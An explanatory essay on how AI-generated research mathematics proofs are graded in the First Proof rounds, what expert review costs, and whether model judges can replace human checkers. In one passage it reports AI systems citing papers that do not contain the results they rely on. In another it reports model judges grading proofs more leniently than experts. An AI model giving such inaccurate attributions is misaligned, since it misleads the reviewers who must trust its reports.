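Research mathematics problems have no official solutions to mark answers against until someone writes them. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not published. *First Proof* (2026), which describes the pilot round, notes that producing such problems takes substantial human effort. Checking the answers was hard too. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes AI answers with a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

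For the second round, in June 2026, 30 specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade 39 proofs without knowing which of four systems had written each one. If they worked eight hours a day, grading took about 12 person-hours per proof, which would cost about $1,100 at $90 an hour. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its ten proofs for a total of $117.

In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), two or three referees read each proof and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The first two grades counted as a pass. The editors then turned the referees' recommendations into one verdict.

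Some disagreements between referees hardly mattered. For example, two referees thought the mathematics in a computability theory proof was correct, but one considered the proof essentially flawless and the other asked for minor revisions because of unclear wording. The editors chose minor revisions.

The line between minor and major revisions mattered more, because it separated a pass from a fail. A referee who was unsure about an error had to judge whether a specialist could be trusted to fix it without further review. Two referees can agree about every line of a proof and still disagree about that. Abouzaid and colleagues counted seven problems with at least one passing proof, while Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives six or seven because some answers were so close to the line.

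The way the proofs were written made the referees' work harder. The systems often explained routine steps in great detail and hurried through the difficult ones, and some cited papers that did not contain the result needed. Moskowitz writes in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some correct proofs were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them.

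For the October round, the organisers had referees grade correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so poor citations no longer affected the grade for the mathematics (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). Wrong answers now earned negative scores, which gave systems a reason to leave a problem unanswered rather than submit a bad proof that someone would have to read. Anthropic's system, Siege, left some problems unanswered.

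First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten new problems for $36, and that ProofCouncil, an academic system that calls several models, solved nine for $1,888. Every problem was solved by at least one system. But the referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, advises against pooling the June and October results because both the problems and the scoring changed.

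### A test any project can run

A team can measure whether its own experts still add anything by comparing the expert alone, the model alone, and the two together.

1. Have an expert and the model answer the same questions separately. Keep all the questions on which they disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree.
2. Show the expert the model's answer and reasoning, and record the expert's revised answer. Have a second group of experts reconsider their answers without seeing the model's, to measure the effect of a second look.
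3. Settle each question by a method that relies on neither of them, such as a machine-checked proof, an independent calculation or an experiment.
4. Count the questions that the expert and model together got right and the model alone got wrong, then count the reverse.

In the first audit in *DeepFact*, the expert corrected the agent on 19 claims and wrongly overruled it on eight, a net gain of 11. If experts did as much harm as good, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 20, so the evidence for a gain is only moderate. A team would need about 105 disputed questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

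If each of the 63 disputed claims took an hour to audit at $90, the 11 extra correct verdicts would cost about $515 each. The team should repeat the test with each new model, because the agent could get 55 verdicts right instead of 40 while the expert's time costs the same.

A sample of agreed answers is worth auditing because the expert and the agent can both be wrong. In *DeepFact*, both were wrong on 16 of the 80 claims outside the disputed group, and auditing only disagreements would have left those errors uncorrected.

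The test works only for questions that someone can settle, which are the ones models are best at. It can't show whether an expert is better than a model at choosing a research problem or explaining a proof.

### Whether the demand will last

People who expect experts to remain necessary emphasise this second kind of work. Chandra and colleagues write that current agents are not good at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. When asked for new problems, the agents also concentrate on details a physicist might find uninteresting. Chandra and colleagues base both claims on their own experience, not measurement. Moskowitz reports a similar anecdote from Nikhil Srivastava, one of *First Proof*'s organisers, whose colleague used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months and found one of them really good.

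The evidence about judging proofs is firmer. In *QEDBENCH*, several model judges gave university-level proofs higher scores than human experts did, by as much as 0.36 on average. That is more than half the gap between a proof with a fundamental logical failure and one with a lapse in presentation. But the judges included models such as Llama 4 Maverick, which are now well behind the best.

Greater mathematical skill doesn't enable a model to settle a dispute about standards. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to review 40 proofs on which human graders and cheaper model judges disagreed, and it agreed with the humans on 22. Its decisions usually depended on a technical judgment, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Someone has to make that rule, but a model can then apply it. For example, Nie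 and colleagues instructed their model judge to count it as an error if a proof uses a theorem without checking its conditions.

Experts can also notice that a judge is applying the wrong standard. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a model judge marked some proofs as incomplete because they lacked a case that a longer human proof included. Two mathematically trained reviewers found that the statement did not require that case and accepted the proofs.

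Data vendors have a commercial interest in this position. Handshake sells the expert review that Tkachenko and colleagues recommend. Turing, which supplied the markers for *Hard2Verify*, benefits if buyers conclude that proofs need human marking. Model developers have the opposite interest, and most of the *DeepFact* team works at one, Amazon. Results that go against the publisher's interest deserve more weight, such as Scale AI's finding that criteria written by models can match those written by physicians.

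The opposing view is that models will take over the checking too. GPT-5, a 2025 model, already did well on *Hard2Verify*. It scored 86.5%, the average of the share of correct steps it approved and the share of wrong steps it caught. Weaker models approved nearly everything. Letting a judge reason at greater length helped considerably, but a majority vote among many quick judgements did not.

Huang and colleagues also replaced their human auditors with agents. In every pairing, the auditing agent's verdicts were better than those the audited agent had reached alone, and weaker auditors did about as well as stronger ones. The agents seem to have been limited by the evidence they had found rather than by their ability to weigh it. The team plans to let agents make most future corrections and to bring experts back once more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

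Other evidence for automated checking is weaker than it looks. In *ComBench* (2026), human auditors accepted 45 of 50 scores that a model judge had given to proofs, called four debatable and rejected one. But the audit records included the judge's score and reasons, which may have influenced the auditors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests automated checkers only on proofs from *First Proof* on which the referees agreed. This makes the labels reliable, but a checker could do well on the test and still fail on proofs that divide specialists.

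The amount of material to check may matter more than any of these scores. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematics problems on October 6, 2026, 42% of them with a complete proof in Lean. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. At the 12 hours per proof estimated for the June grading, specialists would need about 2,600 hours to check the roughly 216 results without a complete Lean proof, as much time as five meetings like the one at Harvard. For the results with a complete Lean proof, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, which is much quicker than reading the proof.

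Experts can't keep up with output on this scale, so models will probably do most of the first reading, whether or not they do it as well. Developers could still need experts for disputes, standards and spot checks but buy far fewer hours from them, which would reduce vendors' sales. In *DeepFact*, accuracy was highest at the last audit, and that round took less than 6% of the experts' total time.
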